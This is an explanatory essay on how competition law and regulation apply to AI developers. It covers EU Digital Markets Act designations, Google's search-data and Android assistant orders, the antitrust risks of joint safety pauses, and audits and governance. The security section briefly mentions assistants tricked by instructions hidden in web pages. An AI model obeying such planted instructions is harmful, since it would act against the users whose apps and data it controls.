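The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to a list of services that includes search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants. A company becomes a "gatekeeper" for one of these services mainly by passing thresholds for financial size and number of users, such as 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds if it finds, after an investigation, that the company is an important gateway with an entrenched position.

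The Commission used that second route for cloud computing. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure hadn't met the numerical criteria (The News International, 2026, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*), but they were the two largest cloud providers in the EU. On December 8, 2026, they became the first cloud services the act covers (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). They have six months to comply with duties such as making it easier for customers to move their data. This could help an AI developer change cloud providers, but it won't produce more chips. The Commission is still examining, in a separate inquiry, whether the DMA suits cloud computing.

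The European Commission has not yet designated any AI assistant as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). ChatGPT's search feature alone has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the DMA's user threshold. To designate ChatGPT, the Commission would still have to classify it as one of the services the DMA lists and show that businesses depend on it to reach customers.

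Punishing a gatekeeper can still be slow. On July 23, 2026, the European Commission fined Google €890 million for favoring its own services in search results and for restricting app developers (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). It had opened the investigations 28 months earlier, and it is still discussing with Google how the search ruling applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode. Ordinary EU competition law is even slower. Three weeks before the fine, the EU's highest court confirmed a €4.125 billion penalty over Google's conduct on Android (PPC Land, 2026), eight years after the Commission had ruled against the company.

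### Two European orders on search data and Android

The DMA also lets the Commission specify how a gatekeeper must meet a duty, without finding that the gatekeeper has broken the law. The Commission opened two such proceedings against Google on January 27, 2026, and finished both on July 16.

Google has had to share search data with other search engines in Europe since March 2024, but the dataset it offered attracted almost no buyers. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) explains why. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. It gave no location more precise than a country, and the data were on average four and a half months old when they arrived. A small search engine could learn little from this about rare, local or recent queries.

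For up to five years, Google must now supply daily records with more precise locations at a price based on its costs. AI chatbots that search the web can also receive the data. Recipients may use it only to develop and improve search services, and Google keeps its algorithms, according to BTW Media. Google must begin sharing the data in January 2027.

In *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements*, Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute objects to the American version of this remedy. He argues that if competitors need Google's data, then Google's advantage goes beyond the default placement at issue in the case. Mehta's answer was that the contracts had brought in much of the data. This objection doesn't apply to the European order, because its duty to share doesn't depend on how Google got its lead. But both remedies may have little effect, since Allcott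 and colleagues estimated that sharing data with Bing would hardly change Google's market share.

The Android order may matter more for AI. Google must open 11 Android features to competing assistants free of charge, on other manufacturers' phones as well as its own, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Users will be able to wake another company's assistant by voice, even with the screen off, and let it read the screen, change settings or order food through another app. The Commission says many of these features are now available almost exclusively to Gemini. Competitors will also get equal access to the AI models already on the phone, or be able to run their own under the same conditions.

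Mehta refused a similar request in the American case, so Android users in Europe could soon have a better choice of assistants than those in the United States. Google has until August 2027 to open most of the features, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. If Google gives Gemini a new function within any of the 11 features, it must give competitors the same function at the same time. But phone makers may still sell the default position, so Google can keep paying to make Gemini the assistant people see first.

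### When opening access creates security risks

An assistant that can read messages and operate other apps could do a lot of damage if it were badly made or if a criminal tricked it with instructions hidden in a web page. The Commission therefore allows Google to restrict five of the 11 Android features, including screen automation, to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. Independent organizations will take part in certifying assistants, and each decision must come within four weeks.

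These five features are among the most useful to an assistant that carries out tasks. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticizes the arrangement for giving Google back some of the discretion that the Commission's earlier draft had taken away. The four-week limit and the outside certifiers should make it harder for Google to delay a competitor, but Google will write the standards, and the final version isn't due until May 2027.

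Sharing search data raises similar problems. Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, told the Commission in May 2026 that anonymizing the searcher isn't enough to take the data outside privacy law. A query can also name somebody else, and Talus (2026) noted that the law still protects that person. For example, a search for a neighbor's criminal record can still identify the neighbor, even though it may be impossible to tell who made the search.

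The American judgment's yearly checks on recipients, including one for national-security risks, reflect a similar worry about misuse. Google had warned that offering so much valuable data would make "the incentives for mischief" enormous. The court expected well-known competitors such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to pass easily. A new company with foreign investors might find it harder, even though it could do more for competition than another large American company.

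In the United States the plaintiffs decide who qualifies to receive Google's data, but in Europe Google may assess whether a recipient poses serious security or data protection risks before sharing anything, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google knows its data best, but it also benefits when it turns a competitor away.

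These risks would be much greater if an authority ordered a developer to share a frontier model, because a court can stop future deliveries of search data but nobody can recall a copied model. Refusing to share can also raise competition concerns. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organizations, and competition authorities usually object when a dominant company supplies some customers and refuses others. Security was a good reason for Anthropic to do so. But a developer could give the same reason for refusing a harmless competitor, and an authority without its own technical experts would struggle to tell whether the security concern was real.

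### When cooperation on safety could be illegal

Competitors that agree to restrict competition can break the law even if none of them has market power. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids such agreements when they are unreasonable. Courts condemn a few types, such as price fixing, almost automatically, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Article 101 of the EU treaty is roughly similar.

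In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined how competition law, mainly European, would apply to proposed cooperation between AI developers. One proposal was the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with and start helping another careful developer that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Such a promise could remove a competitor from the market. Hua and Belfield argued that developers could reduce most of the legal risks by designing their cooperation carefully, for example by limiting the information they exchange.

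A shared safety test would usually be lawful. Suppose five developers agree to have an independent laboratory run the same test on each new model, to see whether it can help with biological weapons, and publish the results. Each company still makes its own decisions about prices and releases. Customers learn something useful, and no competitor is shut out.

The agreement becomes riskier if the test excludes smaller companies. A $5 million test would cost 0.05% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, but 25% for a startup that takes in $20 million. If cloud companies then refused to serve anyone without a certificate, the startup could argue that its larger competitors had organized a boycott. In a 1988 case about the American electrical code, steel conduit makers had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit, a competing product. The Supreme Court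 refused to protect them from antitrust liability.

A shared standard can also discourage companies from doing more than it requires. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement among German carmakers not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI developers that promised one another not to exceed a certain level of safety testing would face a similar legal problem. A common minimum that leaves everyone free to do better is much easier to defend.

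A joint pause is the hardest case. If the same five developers agreed not to train any larger models for six months, they would be agreeing to hold back better products. They would say that the products were dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. An engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would make buildings unsafe. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow companies to defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

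The developers could respond that a pause triggered by a failed safety test is narrower than a general ban on competing, and that an AI disaster could hurt people who never bought the product. No court has ruled on such a pause, but the developers would be taking a large risk. Even if the Justice Department sent them a favorable letter, American states and private plaintiffs could still sue, and customers who win can collect three times their losses.

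*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) compares four ways of arranging a pause. Each developer could decide for itself under public pressure, they could all sign an agreement, they could hire the same auditor and promise to stop if it found a dangerous capability, or the law could require them to stop. A pause that each company decides on independently is lawful, as OpenAI's pauses in 2026 presumably were, but a company that stops alone may fall behind its competitors. An agreement would reduce that risk but increase the legal risk, and only a legal requirement addresses both.

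Developers may jointly ask for such a law, because American courts protect lobbying even by competitors. Another route is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defense. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

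Sharing information about threats carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to pause development. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that the three companies were using the group to share signs that others were distilling their models, but that uncertainty about antitrust law limited what they told one another.

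Official guidance only partly helps AI companies that want to share safety warnings. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threats was unlikely to break the law. A warning about a new way to bypass models' safeguards seems similar to sharing a cybersecurity threat. A warning that a competitor's next model will be unusually powerful and will come out in March is much closer to the commercial information that companies aren't supposed to exchange. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. Guidance written specifically for AI safety could be short and would cost very little.

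### Licenses, audits and other tools outside competition law

A licensing law could require developers to get permission before training or using a model above a set level of capability. Unlike competition law, it could apply to a model that the developer never sells, and a regulator could refuse permission before any harm occurred. But an expensive licensing process would add to the fixed costs that already favor a few large developers, who would also have the most influence over the rules. Exempting less capable models would help startups that stay behind the frontier, but not those trying to reach it.

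Audits are better suited to addressing influence over information. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* that the EU gave ChatGPT this designation under its Digital Services Act in August 2026. Companies with this status must assess risks to elections and public debate, take steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit every year. They face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. These obligations apply without a finding of market power or harm to a competitor. Audits can miss problems, but they require someone outside the company to check for them.

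Incident reporting can reveal what is happening inside an AI developer. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of frontier models to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The largest developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models. This is one of the few legal duties that directly concerns power over the technology, but the developers write the assessments themselves, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of their size.

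Public computing gives universities and small companies access to chips they couldn't afford. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, has about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips. That is plenty for testing other developers' models and for much academic research, but only around a twentieth of the number xAI had running in Memphis in 2024. A government would have to spend many times more, and keep spending every year, to create a public competitor at the frontier.

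Corporate governance rules can limit what a company's leaders do with its technology. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company can choose a majority of the board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained safety commitments, including one that lets a committee stop a release. These bodies can act within a day, whereas a court may need years, and their oversight can cover models the company never releases. But directors depend heavily on what managers tell them, and staff can resist their decisions. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.
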